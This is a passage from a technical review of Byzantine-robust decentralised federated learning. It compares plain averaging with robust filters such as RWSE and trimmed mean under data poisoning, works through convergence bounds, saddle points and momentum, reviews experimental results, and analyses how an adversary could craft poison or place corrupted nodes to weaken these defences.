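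Peng and colleagues also prove lower bounds of order $\delta^2\min(A^2,H^2)$ for the mean and $\delta_{\max}^2\min(A^2,H^2)$ for filters that return $z$ whenever all honest inputs equal $z$ and form a majority. The trimmed mean, FABA and IOS have this property (IOS if a node may also drop its own vector). Centred clipping and clipped gossip don't, because their output always moves slightly towards the bad inputs.

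The proof for filters uses two situations that look identical to every node. Four honest nodes are linked to one another, and each also receives vectors from two of four poisoned nodes. In one situation, all the honest nodes have label 1 and all the poisoned nodes have label 2. In the other, two honest nodes have label 2 and every other node has label 1. In both situations, each honest node receives four vectors for label 1 and two for label 2, so the filter gives the same output, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

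When $A$ and $H$ are of the same order, Peng and colleagues summarise the comparison as $\delta_{\max}^2H^2$ for the best filter of this class against $\delta^2H^2$ for the mean, and conclude that the mean does better whenever $\delta < \delta_{\max}$. The proof doesn't quite establish this, because $\delta$ is at least as high as $\delta_{\max}$ in all the networks it constructs. In the one just described, half of the nodes are poisoned but $\delta_{\max}$ is only 1/3. The lower bound therefore doesn't show that filters do badly when $\delta < \delta_{\max}$. The ring of thirty hospitals is an example where they do. The trimmed mean and FABA fail there in the same way as RWSE, with an error close to $\delta_{\max}$ times the honest spread although $\delta$ is only 1/30.

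With a server, or on a complete graph, the two rates are equal and the mean's advantage is smaller. Peng and colleagues showed in 2024 that every filter's $\rho$ is at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1. Their bounds for the mean and for filters have the same constants, so the mean has the better guarantee if $A$ is below $H/(1-2\delta)$ when at most a third of the nodes are poisoned, or below $H/\delta$ when more are. The threshold is $1.25H$ with 10% of the nodes poisoned and $2.5H$ with 30% or 40%.

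### Experiments on three networks

Peng and colleagues trained models on ten nodes, one of which had flipped labels, so that digit $b$ became $9-b$. They used softmax regression on handwritten digits (MNIST) and ResNet18, a neural network for images, on CIFAR100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They divided the data among the nodes at random, moderately unevenly, or so that no two nodes shared a class.

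The two-castle graph is dense, with $\delta_{\max} = 1/9$ and $\delta = 1/10$. On the line, the poisoned node separates the honest nodes into two groups. On the fan, the honest nodes form a line and the poisoned node is connected to all of them, so the nodes at the ends have $\delta_{\max} = 1/3$.

The experiments also included RFA, which approximates the geometric median, and LFighter, which groups gradients into clusters and discards the cluster that looks poisoned.

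| Network | Similar data | Moderately different data | No shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | All methods close to training without an attack | FABA and IOS best | The mean among the best; most filters lose accuracy |
| Line | All methods close to training without an attack | All methods lose accuracy | The mean best; trimmed mean, FABA, IOS, RFA and LFighter drop sharply |
| Fan | Filters such as IOS ahead of the mean | Filters begin to lose accuracy | The mean best; trimmed mean, FABA and IOS drop sharply |

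The results on the line and the fan support the main claim. The result on the two-castle graph is a weaker test of the theory, because rates of 1/9 and 1/10 imply errors only 11% apart. The constants in the proofs of the filters' lower bound and the mean's upper bound differ by a factor of 32 in the squared error, so the theory can't predict which method should have the smaller error there.

Training a larger network, ResNet34, on the Tiny-ImageNet photographs over the two-castle graph gave a similar but weaker result. The mean was worse than the filters on similar and moderately different data, and slightly worse than RFA when nodes shared no classes. It stayed among the top three methods when two or three of the ten nodes were poisoned, and when one of twenty or thirty nodes was poisoned.

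The split without shared classes is the hardest case for a filter. With one digit per node, each honest node is the only source of its digit, so a filter that always drops one of these nodes removes a tenth of the task. No honest node has the poisoned node's digit, so even with a perfect filter, the model would be unlikely to exceed 90% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of all ten digits. Data from twenty hospitals with different mixes of the same diseases would probably be closer to the moderately different splits, where filters often did better.

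The server-based experiments of Peng and colleagues showed the same pattern. In softmax regression with ten workers, one of them poisoned, the mean was clearly less accurate than the filters when the workers had similar data, but it was the most accurate method when each worker had its own class. This also held when the attacker kept changing each label to the class the current model rated least likely.

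### The case for filters

The plain mean is still vulnerable to an attacker who can change more than labels. Multiplying the pixel values at one node by 1,000 can make its gradient about 1,000 times longer, and the mean's error grows in proportion. With arbitrary corruption, $A$ is infinite and the plain mean has no guarantee.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) defend filters on these grounds in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*. They ask whether protection against Byzantine nodes is excessive if nodes only suffer from bad data. They consider training with a server and smooth objectives that satisfy the PL inequality. If $f$ of $n$ workers have arbitrarily corrupted datasets, they prove that no algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an excess in the objective below the order of $\frac fn\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}$, where $G$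 is again the root-mean-square distance of the honest gradients from their mean. For small shares of bad workers, this agrees with the limit that Allouah and colleagues proved. A trimmed mean combined with momentum (each worker sends a running average of its gradients) reaches this order even against Byzantine workers. Defending against Byzantine workers instead of only bad data therefore increases the final error by at most a constant factor.

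The result is consistent with the case for the mean. In the proof's hard example, the data points at $f$ workers lie $\frac{G}{\mu}\sqrt{n/f}$ from everyone else's. Plain averaging would shift the model by $f/n$ of that distance, giving an excess loss of $\frac fn\cdot\frac{G^2}{2\mu}$, the same order as the best any algorithm can guarantee. The mean fails only when the attacker's gradients lie much further out, where a filter can easily detect them. Peng and colleagues likewise attribute the difference between the two conclusions to whether the disturbance is bounded.

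Farhadkhani and colleagues also analyse attacks that alter some of the records at every worker, for which RAGD has no guarantee. If each worker has $b$ corrupted samples among $m$, the best achievable excess grows by a term of order $\frac bm\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of gradients across each worker's samples. This term doesn't depend on how much the workers differ, so when they differ a lot, an attacker with a fixed number of bad records does more damage by concentrating them at a few workers.

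### What carries over to RAGD

Peng and colleagues analyse an algorithm that filters models after every gradient step. They didn't test RWSE or RAGD's schedule of averaging the models first and filtering only the gradients. The closest evidence comes from the server-based experiments, where the filters acted on gradients (in the form of momentum) and the mean still did better than the filters on the most unequal data.

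The argument for the mean applies directly to RAGD, because RWSE with $\varepsilon = 0$ is the plain weighted mean. The gradient error per node in RAGD's convergence proof is then $\delta D + L_1r$ instead of $c(\varepsilon)(\kappa+2L_1r) + L_1r$. The local contamination rate affects only the number of averaging rounds, since a large poisoned gradient pushes its neighbours' models further apart than the others.

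The argument against filters applies only partly to RAGD. RAGD doesn't need $\lambda < 1$ or a connected honest network, because the poisoned nodes average models correctly and pass them on. On the line, where filters on models have no guarantee, RAGD has $\varepsilon = 1/3$ with the standard weights that nodes compute from their numbers of links. Its filter constant is then 5.7, which is large but finite.

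On the fan, RAGD does much better than one would expect from the local rate. The poisoned node has nine links, so the standard weights are 1/10 for each link and 1/10 for the node itself. The contaminated weight is therefore 0.1, as on a complete graph, even though the poisoned node makes up a third of some neighbourhoods.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the honest nodes also keep all their honest neighbours, because each neighbour weighs more than $\varepsilon$ and RWSE restores it if it is dropped. However, this works only if it is safe to assume that only the central node is poisoned. If a node inside the line could be poisoned instead, its weight of 0.4 raises $\varepsilon$ to 0.4 and the filter constant to 14.8.

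RAGD's threat model also allows a protection for the mean that neither group examines. Poisoned nodes run the prescribed software, so that software can reject pixel values outside the valid range or shorten every gradient to a maximum length $C$. With the length limit, the displacement is at most $2C$ whatever the attacker does to the data. The limit must be high enough not to shorten honest gradients, and it is useless against Byzantine nodes, which can ignore it.

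### Choosing between the mean and a filter

For nodes that follow the protocol, the choice between averaging and filtering depends on how $\delta D$ compares with the filter's error, for which $c(\varepsilon)\kappa$ is a cautious estimate. The type of data and the software's input checks give an upper limit on $D$, and a trial run on data known to be clean gives a rough estimate of $\kappa$.

If the nodes' data is similar, $\kappa$ is small, a bad gradient is easy to spot, and filtering does little harm even without an attack. Filtering is also better if nothing limits $D$. Plain averaging is better if attackers can change only labels or bounded inputs, the nodes' data differs strongly, and some neighbourhoods are small enough for one bad node to carry much of the weight.

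The case for plain averaging is also stronger when attacks are unlikely. Poisoning adds error to the mean only in runs where it occurs, whereas a filter set to a positive $\varepsilon$ can drop unusual honest nodes in every run. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, dropping its data may be worse than including a few mislabelled images from elsewhere.

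## What is known for non-convex training

Under the PL inequality, the gradient can be zero only where the loss reaches its minimum value. The loss of a neural network usually has other points with zero gradient, so RAGD's convergence theorem doesn't cover neural networks. It helps to ask separately whether training reaches a point with a small gradient, whether that point is a good minimum, and whether the resulting model works on new data.

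Most of the published theory addresses only whether training reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that guaranteeing a global minimum of a non-convex function is NP-hard, so a stationary point is the most that can be guaranteed in general.

### A small gradient follows from RAGD's own proof

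Mao and colleagues don't state a bound for general non-convex objectives, but their PL proof contains nearly everything needed for one. In that proof, each step lowers $f(\bar x[t])$ by at least $\bigl(\|\nabla f(\bar x[t])\|^2 - \xi^2\bigr)/(2L)$. This uses only smoothness and the bound $\xi$ on the gradient error, and the PL inequality enters one line later. Suppose that $f$ never falls below some value $f^*$. Adding up the changes over $T$ steps cancels all the intermediate values of $f$ and leaves

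$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla f(\bar x[t])\|^2 \le \frac{2L\,(f(\bar x[0])-f^*)}{T} + \xi^2.$$

In the earlier worked example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$, the error per node is $\xi/p \approx 0.70$. If the average objective starts 10 units above its lower bound, the first term shrinks to the size of the second after about 166 steps. Over a long run, the root-mean-square gradient of the average objective is at most about 0.70, compared with $\kappa = 1$ for a clean hospital that trains alone.

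The earlier lower bound for a single use of the filter also applies to whole training runs when the nodes' gradients differ by the same amounts at every point. No algorithm can then guarantee a gradient below $\varepsilon\kappa$, which is 0.1 in this example. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) likewise describes a remaining gradient as characteristic of all Byzantine-robust algorithms when the nodes' data differs.

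The bound is on an average over the run, so a few gradients, including the last one, may be much larger. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which covers training with a server, explicitly states its non-convex guarantee for a randomly drawn iterate, not the final one. RAGD's nodes could get the same kind of guarantee by agreeing on a random stopping time before the run.

The derivation also requires $\kappa$ and the smoothness constants to hold at every point the models visit. In the strongly convex case, the models stay in a known ball. In the non-convex case they may not, but $f$ can rise only on steps where the gradient is shorter than $\xi$, and by at most $\xi^2/(2L)$ per step. If $f \le h$ wherever the gradient is that short, then $f$ never exceeds the larger of its starting value and $h + \xi^2/(2L)$. If the points below that level form a bounded set, $\kappa$ only has to hold on and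 near that set. The argument is still circular, since $\xi$ depends on $\kappa$.

### Guarantees for other decentralised methods

Several other methods have comparable guarantees, mostly against Byzantine nodes. The Byzantine guarantees also cover poisoned nodes if the target is the average over honest nodes.

Peng and colleagues allow the data to differ between nodes, but their bounds for filters and for the plain weighted mean assume that nodes compute full gradients. Nodes usually estimate gradients from small random samples called minibatches, a case the paper leaves to future work.

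Yang and Ghaderi's analysis of their remove-then-clip rule allows both minibatches and data that differ between nodes. Their bound contains the spectral gap $s$, a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the honest nodes average slowly. The theorem requires the weight of bad neighbours to be at most of order $s^2$. On the earlier ring of twenty hospitals, $s^2$ is about 0.001, whereas a single bad neighbour has a weight of 1/3.

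Gaucher and colleagues also cover minibatches and honest nodes with different data. Let $\theta = 2kb/\mu_2$ be the bad neighbours' weight as a fraction of the maximum allowed in their proof. With one round of filtered averaging per gradient step, the squared gradient norm settles at the order of $G^2/(s^2(1-\theta)^2)$, where $G$ is the root-mean-square distance of the honest gradients from their mean. With roughly $1/(s(1-\theta))$ rounds per step, it settles at the order of $\theta G^2/(s(1-\theta))$. For $s = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.5$, these are $400G^2$ and $10G^2$, up to constant factors. As in RAGD, extra communication reduces the final error. That error still depends on the network, whereas $\xi$ depends on the network only through $\varepsilon$ and the chosen $r$.

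BALANCE, the method of Fang and colleagues, assumes that all nodes draw data from the same source. A node accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to its own, with a threshold that starts at a fraction $\gamma$ of the length of its own model and shrinks during the run. It then gives weight $\alpha$ to its own model and $1-\alpha$ to the average of the accepted ones. If no gradient is longer than $g$ and no model longer than $R$, the final squared gradient is at most

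$$4L\eta\sigma^2 + \frac{4\gamma(1-\alpha)\,gR}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the minibatch gradients. The second term grows as the steps shrink. With the settings used for handwritten digits ($\gamma = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.0003$), it equals $2{,}000\,gR$. The squared gradient is at most $g^2$ by assumption, so the theorem adds nothing unless $g$ is more than 2,000 times $R$. The term is also the same for any number of attackers, even none. BALANCE may work well, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

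*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) removes the remaining error by detecting Byzantine nodes statistically and cutting them off before training. The gradient then tends to zero at a rate that improves with the number of nodes. The detection guarantee doesn't yet cover nodes whose data differ, which is also the hard case for filters.

| Method | Minibatches | Different data | Bad nodes | Remaining squared gradient |
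|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGD, as derived above | No | Yes | Poisoned | $(\xi/p)^2$ |
| Plain weighted mean | No | Yes | Poisoned, with bounded gradients | Order $\delta^2A^2$ |
| Remove-then-clip | Yes | Yes | Byzantine | Order $\delta_{\max}H^2/s^2$, with $\delta_{\max}$ measured by weight |
| Filtered gossip, several rounds | Yes | Yes | Byzantine | Order $\theta G^2/(s(1-\theta))$ |
| BALANCE | Yes | No | Byzantine | Too large to be informative at the tested settings |
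| Detection before training | Yes | No | Byzantine | None |

Most of these results are recent. In *BRIDGE*, Yang and Bajwa (2019) apply a trimmed mean to the neighbours' models and prove convergence for strongly convex losses when all nodes' data comes from one source, but they study non-convex learning only through experiments. According to Gaucher and colleagues, a 2022 version of the method still assumes that the nodes' losses are alike.

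### Minibatch noise hides poison

RAGD's theorem assumes that each node computes its gradient over all its data. This is too slow for large networks, so nodes use minibatches. The gradients of two honest nodes then differ because of random sampling as well as differences in their data.

If two honest gradients are $\kappa = 1$ apart and minibatch noise adds an independent random error with a root-mean-square length of $\sigma = 1$ to each, the typical distance between them rises to $\sqrt{1 + 2} \approx 1.73$. A poisoned gradient can then lie farther from the honest ones without standing out. The honest errors average out over many steps, but a poisoned node can push in the same direction every time.

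Smaller steps don't solve this, because the filter's error depends on how widely the vectors spread at each step. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove it for training with a server. As before, let $\omega$ be the factor in the filter's squared error, and let $G$ and $B$ describe how much the honest gradients differ. For smooth non-convex objectives, the average squared gradient settles at the order of

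$$\frac{\omega\,(\sigma^2 + G^2)}{1-\omega B^2}.$$

If each worker instead sends its momentum, a running average $m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)g_t$ of its minibatch gradients $g_t$, the $\sigma^2$ in this expression disappears. The remaining error, of order $\omega G^2/(1-\omega B^2)$, comes from differences between the workers' data. Ruan and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds for these two algorithms, which show that the error from differing data is unavoidable with or without momentum and that the error from noise is unavoidable without momentum.

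Momentum works because it averages the noise over time before filtering. In the long run, it multiplies the noise variance by $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, which is 0.053 for $\beta = 0.9$. The typical distance in the example falls from 1.73 to 1.05, close to the distance of 1 that the data alone would cause. However, the averaged gradients are now nine steps old on average, so the steps must be small enough that old gradients are still roughly right. Yang and Ghaderi therefore make the weight on the newest gradient proportional to the step size.

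RAGD could filter momenta too. Its averaging rounds keep the models within $r$ of one another at every step, so past gradients are comparable as well. Without noise, two honest momenta would differ by at most $\kappa + 2L_1r$, just as two gradients do. A full proof would still have to deal with the old gradients and the remaining noise. RWSE's guarantee depends on the largest distance between honest vectors, and random noise may make that distance unbounded.

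### A network with two weights

Deep networks cause further problems, most of which already appear in a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Its two weights are $w_1$ and $w_2$, and for an input of 1 it outputs $w_1w_2$. If hospital $i$ wants the output $m_i$, its local function and gradient are

$$f_i(w) = \tfrac12(w_1w_2-m_i)^2, \qquad \nabla f_i(w) = (w_1w_2-m_i)\,(w_2,\,w_1).$$

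Two hospitals' gradients differ by $|m_i-m_j|\,\|w\|$, so no single $\kappa$ works for all weights, and the curvature grows with the square of the weights. Measurements can show that the gradients stayed close during a particular run. For ResNet18, Peng and colleagues found that the honest gradients stayed within a bounded distance of their mean. But RAGD's nodes need bounds on $\kappa$ and the smoothness constants before the run to choose the step size and the number of averaging rounds.

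The origin $w = (0,0)$ is a saddle point if the average $\bar m$ of the $m_i$ is positive. The gradient is zero there, but the objective falls if both weights increase together. RAGD's pseudocode starts every model at zero. That is harmless for a convex objective, but in this network all the gradients are zero at the start, so the models would never change, even on clean data. The nodes would have to start from a shared random point.

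Separate random starts would cause a different problem, because nodes that settle in different basins (regions that lead down to different minima) can each have a good model and get a useless one by averaging. For example, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give the output 1, but their average is the saddle point, which gives 0. Filters that compare models may also treat an honest neighbour in another basin as malicious. RAGD largely avoids these problems by starting all the nodes at the same point and keeping them within $r$ of one another, provided that $r$ is small compared with the basins.

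### How poison can lead training to a saddle point

A bounded gradient error can cancel the true gradient wherever the true gradient is small enough, including near every saddle point. Random noise tends to move a model away from a saddle point, but a poisoned function can push it back at each step.

In one example, five fully connected hospitals have equal weights and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Four originally have a target output of 0.5 and the fifth has a target of 3, so the correct output is the mean, 1. An attacker changes one of the four targets to $-1.9$. The models start at $(1,1)$, which already minimises the original objective.

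Every gradient is a multiple of $(1,1)$. The multiple is 0.5 for each of the three clean hospitals that want 0.5, $-2$ for the one that wants 3, and 2.9 for the poisoned one. The two farthest apart are $-2$ and 2.9. Because $-2$ is slightly farther from the mean of 0.48, RWSE drops the honest hospital's gradient and returns $1.1\,(1,1)$, although the true average gradient is zero.

The same thing happens at every later step. With small steps, both weights shrink together until the model reaches the saddle point at the origin. The true gradient there is zero, so training has succeeded perfectly by the test in the first of the three questions. But the network's output is now 0, when it should be 1, as it was when training began. If the two weights had started slightly unequal, the output would have ended at $-0.1$. With the plain mean, it would have ended at 0.52.

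The attack depends on how much the hospitals differ. Near the origin, the true gradient has length about $\bar m\|w\|$, and the filter's error is at most $c(\varepsilon)$ times the honest spread. If the largest difference between the $m_i$ is below $\bar m/c(\varepsilon)$, the error can't cancel the gradient. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\bar m = 1$, the limit is about 0.62, compared with 2.5 in the example.

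### When the PL inequality is plausible

The best argument that a network reaches a good minimum is that large networks may satisfy the PL inequality on part of their parameter space. Suppose a network produces outputs $u(x)$ for $N$ training targets $y$, and the loss is $f(x) = \tfrac12\|u(x)-y\|^2$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Then

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f\|^2 = \tfrac12(u-y)^{\!\top}JJ^{\!\top}(u-y) \ge \lambda_{\min}(JJ^{\!\top})\,f,$$

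where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. If the network can fit all the targets exactly, the minimum of $f$ is zero, and the PL inequality holds with $\mu = \lambda_{\min}(JJ^{\top})$ wherever this is positive. That requires at least as many parameters as targets, which is what overparameterised means here. It is most plausible for very wide networks close to a random starting point, where $J$ changes little during training.

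The argument relies on the squared loss. Classifiers usually minimise a logistic loss (or its multi-class version), whose gradient on a well-fitted sample is roughly proportional to the loss. The squared gradient then shrinks faster than the loss, so no fixed $\mu$ works as the loss approaches zero.

Even with squared loss, the PL inequality holds only locally. In the network with two weights, $\tfrac12\|\nabla F\|^2 = \|w\|^2(F-F^*)$, where $F$ is the average objective and $F^*$ is its minimum. The inequality therefore holds with $\mu = 1$ wherever $\|w\| \ge 1$, including around $(1,1)$, but fails at the origin. The poisoned run began at a minimiser in the region $\|w\| \ge 1$ and left that region. RAGD's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the inequality holds everywhere.

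A local version is possible if the error is small enough. The PL recursion keeps the gap $F - F^*$ below the larger of its starting value and $(\xi/p)^2/(2\mu)$. Suppose the starting basin contains every nearby point whose gap is within this bound, the same $\mu$, $\kappa$ and smoothness constants hold throughout the basin, and the steps are too short to leave it. Then the models stay in the basin and the rest of the proof works. Mao and colleagues don't prove such a result, and its conditions would be hard to check for a real network.

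RWSE can stop training before it reaches a model that fits every hospital's data exactly, even when overparameterisation makes such a model possible. At that model, all the honest gradients are zero and RWSE returns zero as well, so the filter adds no error. But suppose the network is fully connected with equal weights, and the current model fits every hospital except one. That hospital sends a gradient $v$, and all the others send 0. RWSE drops $v$, so training stops.

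No other filter could safely do better. With $h$ honest hospitals, the average gradient is $v/h$, and the mean squared distance of the gradients from this average is $h-1$ times its squared length, so $G = 0$ but $B^2 = h-1$. Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm has a guarantee unless the share of bad nodes is below $1/(2+B^2)$, which here equals $1/(h+1)$. A single bad node makes up exactly that share, so no algorithm has a guarantee against even one.

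### New data and experiments with neural networks

A low training loss doesn't guarantee good results on new data. A network large enough to fit every sample can memorise mislabelled ones, and the effect on new patients depends on how much those errors change its predictions for similar images. The convergence bounds above don't address generalisation, which a separate line of theory covers, including *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025). Good average accuracy can also hide errors that an attacker has planted for particular inputs.

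Experiments measure performance on new data directly. Fang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits across twenty nodes, four of them malicious. Each node had ten neighbours, and about 80% of its data came from a single class. They report the highest test error among the honest nodes. Two of their attacks change only the malicious nodes' data, one by altering the labels and the other by altering the input features.

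| Method | No attack | Flipped labels | Altered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Krum | 10% | 12% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 12% | 49% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 14% | 14% | 45% |

With ten digits, an error of 90% is no better than guessing. Plain averaging copes with flipped labels but not with altered inputs, so the earlier comparison of averaging and filtering seems to hold for a neural network too. The trimmed mean and the median limit the damage from altered inputs but still misclassify almost half of the test images. These methods combine models, whereas RAGD filters gradients, so the results don't show how well RAGD's filtering would work.

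Besides the ResNet18 tests described earlier, Gaucher and colleagues tested filtered gossip on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. None of these comparisons includes RWSE, and Mao and colleagues tested it only on logistic regression, so its performance on neural networks has to be inferred from its bounds and from experiments with other filters. A first test could apply RWSE once to minibatch gradients and once to momenta, using the same convolutional network and the same altered features.

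## Adversaries who shape the poison around the filter

The proof of RWSE's error bound places no condition on the poisoned vectors, so the bound holds even if an adversary knows how RWSE works and can compute the filter's output in advance. Such an adversary can't shift a node's estimate by more than $c(\varepsilon)\kappa$ in one step, or $c(\varepsilon)(\kappa + 2L_1r)$ when the models differ slightly, but it can choose the poison that does the most damage within that limit.

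Mao and colleagues assume that the adversary fixes the poison before the run, but their proof allows any bad gradient at each step. It also applies the filter's bound separately at every receiving node. The guarantee therefore holds if the adversary rewrites the data during the run, or if a poisoned node sends different gradients to different neighbours. The set of poisoned nodes may also change from step to step, as long as its weight never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in any neighbourhood. The guarantee still requires all nodes to average their models correctly and step along their filtered estimates.

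### Poison that looks like honest data

In the earlier five-node run, the true gradients were 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.5, the right answer was 0.46, and the poisoned fifth node sent 10. Suppose it sends 1.15 instead. The farthest pair is now 0 and 1.15, with weighted total distances of 0.59 and 0.56, so RWSE drops the 0 from an honest node and returns 0.7375. The bound for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ allows an error of 1.62, so the guarantee holds, but plain averaging would have been more accurate.

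| Fifth node sends | RWSE drops | RWSE returns | RWSE's error | Plain mean's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 1.90 |
| 1.15 | 0 | 0.7375 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| −0.46 | 1.0 | 0.085 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The filter catches the poison only above 1.2 or below about −0.47. An attacker who knows the honest gradients would stay just inside one of these limits. In this example, −0.46 does more damage than any value the filter misses above the honest range, because the poison can pass up to about 0.47 below that range but only 0.2 above it.

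At 1.0, the poisoned gradient equals an honest one, so no test could identify it as bad. The filter still more than doubles the error, because it has to drop something and the honest 0 now looks like the outlier. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues note more generally that distance-based filters are suitable only against attacks that produce "noticeably abnormal updates".

The attacker can sustain this without changing anything during the run. With the earlier local functions $\tfrac12(x+b_i)^2$ and $b_5 = 1.15$, the filter drops the same honest node at every step, and the models converge to −0.7375 instead of −0.46. Plain averaging would converge to −0.59.

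### How close an attack can come to the bound

Mao and colleagues don't give an attack that reaches $c(\varepsilon)\kappa$, but a simple construction comes fairly close to the smaller bound for equal weights. In a fully connected network of ten equally weighted nodes, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$, one honest node sends 0, eight send 1, and the poisoned node sends 1.99 instead of its original gradient, 0. RWSE drops the honest 0 and returns 1.11. The correct value is 0.8, so the error is 0.31, compared with a bound of 0.46.

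With equal weights, a whole number $\varepsilon p$ of poisoned nodes and $\varepsilon$ up to 1/3, the same design gives an error that can come arbitrarily close to

$$\frac{\varepsilon(3-2\varepsilon)}{1-\varepsilon}\,\kappa.$$

For small $\varepsilon$, this is about $3\varepsilon\kappa$, compared with about $5\varepsilon\kappa$ for the general bound and about $4\varepsilon\kappa$ for the equal-weights bound. A better proof could therefore lower the equal-weights constant by at most a quarter when $\varepsilon$ is small.

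| Contaminated weight $\varepsilon$ | Error an attack can approach | Bound for equal weights | General bound $c(\varepsilon)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 2.23 | 3.98 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 5.07 | 14.8 |

When $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/3, the poisoned vectors can outnumber the honest ones that remain after the first few drops, and the filter then drops honest vectors until it stops. Such an attack on 100 nodes with $\varepsilon = 0.49$ produces an error of nearly $47\kappa$, against a bound of about $50\kappa$. The guarantee is therefore weak near $\varepsilon = 1/2$ because of the filter itself, and a better proof wouldn't fix this.

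No attack can reach the general bound $c(\varepsilon)\kappa$ when $\varepsilon$ is above 1/3. The proof multiplies the largest possible displacement of a surviving poisoned vector by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which stands for the poisoned share of the kept weight. A share can't exceed 1, but this fraction does once $\varepsilon$ passes 1/3. Replacing it with 1 gives the bound

$$\Bigl(2\varepsilon + \frac{3-4\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\Bigr)\kappa,$$

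which is $7.8\kappa$ instead of $14.8\kappa$ at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. For unequal weights and smaller $\varepsilon$, it remains open how much of the gap an attack could close.

These errors also persist over whole runs. If the ten nodes have quadratic functions with the same curvature $\nu$, every filter makes the same error at every step, and the models end $0.31\kappa/\nu$ from the minimiser. RAGD's PL radius, ignoring the terms with $r$, is $0.61\kappa/\nu$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst-case distance is therefore at least half the theorem's bound.

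### Setting ε too low or too high

All of this assumes that the nodes know a valid $\varepsilon$. If the true contaminated weight exceeds $\varepsilon$, some arbitrarily extreme poison can survive the filter, and the error is unbounded.

The five nodes can illustrate both kinds of mistake. In one attack, the fifth node sends 1.15. In the other, the fourth and fifth nodes both send 10. The right answer is 0.46 in both cases.

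| Assumed $\varepsilon$ | Error if one node sends 1.15 | Error if two nodes send 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain mean) | 0.13 | 3.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 2.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the filter drops only one of the two extreme vectors. If the attackers sent 1,000 instead of 10, the error would be about 250. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the filter drops both, but when the only poison is the 1.15, it drops two honest nodes instead. A larger $\varepsilon$ thus protects against obvious attacks by more nodes than expected, but makes a subtle attack by one node more harmful. The nodes can't determine the right setting from the gradients, because an attacker can choose poison that resembles an honest gradient.

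### Which nodes the adversary corrupts

The number of poisoned nodes matters less than where they are. In the ring of twenty hospitals with weights of 1/3, RAGD with $\varepsilon = 1/3$ can tolerate two poisoned hospitals at least three places apart. If an attacker picks two neighbours instead, each receives two bad gradients, its own and the other's, and one honest gradient.

Suppose all the original gradients are 0 and both poisoned hospitals send $v$. The filters at those two hospitals then drop the honest 0 and return $v$, while every other hospital's filter drops $v$. The mean of the twenty steps is off by $v/10$, the same error as with plain averaging, and the attacker can make $v$ arbitrarily large. The averaging rounds then spread the error to the other hospitals.

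If someone tests RAGD by choosing two hospitals on this ring at random, the hospitals will be too close together in about 21% of trials. With three hospitals, at least two will be too close in 54% of trials. An attacker who knows the network can choose hospitals that are too close every time. Gaucher and colleagues note the same weakness in their guarantee for filtered gossip, which may hold when the Byzantine nodes are well spread but fail when an adversary chooses their positions.

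Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, study this choice directly. They score a set of Byzantine nodes by how much of the honest nodes' averaging weight comes from it over $T$ rounds. For $h$ honest nodes and a mixing matrix $A$, the score is

$$\Phi_T = \frac1h\sum_{i \notin S_b}\;\sum_{k\in S_b}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}(A^t)_{ki}.$$

Computing the score requires no training. Across six families of networks, nodes chosen with it consistently did more damage, both in attacks that lower general accuracy and in backdoor attacks, which make the model misclassify inputs containing a particular trigger. The chosen positions remained effective when honest nodes used Byzantine-robust filters, although the score assumes plain averaging.

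Most earlier tests don't let the adversary choose where the bad nodes sit. Of seven papers that Gabrielli and Tolomei review, one uses a fully connected network, where position is irrelevant. The others place the bad nodes at random, by hand, by number of links in one type of network, or at the end of the list of nodes. A filter can look strong in such a test because the bad nodes are in positions where they do little damage.

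The worst attacker positions for RAGD may differ from those with the highest score. On the ring, two neighbouring attackers have half the score of two distant ones after one round, because part of their weight goes to each other, but only the neighbouring pair defeats RWSE. Corrupting the best-connected node may not help the attacker either. On the earlier fan network, each receiver easily outvotes the poisoned centre, even though the centre has nine links. A node with a single link can be more dangerous, since it may give itself more than half of the weight and then follow its own bad gradient.

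### What a fixed dataset can imitate

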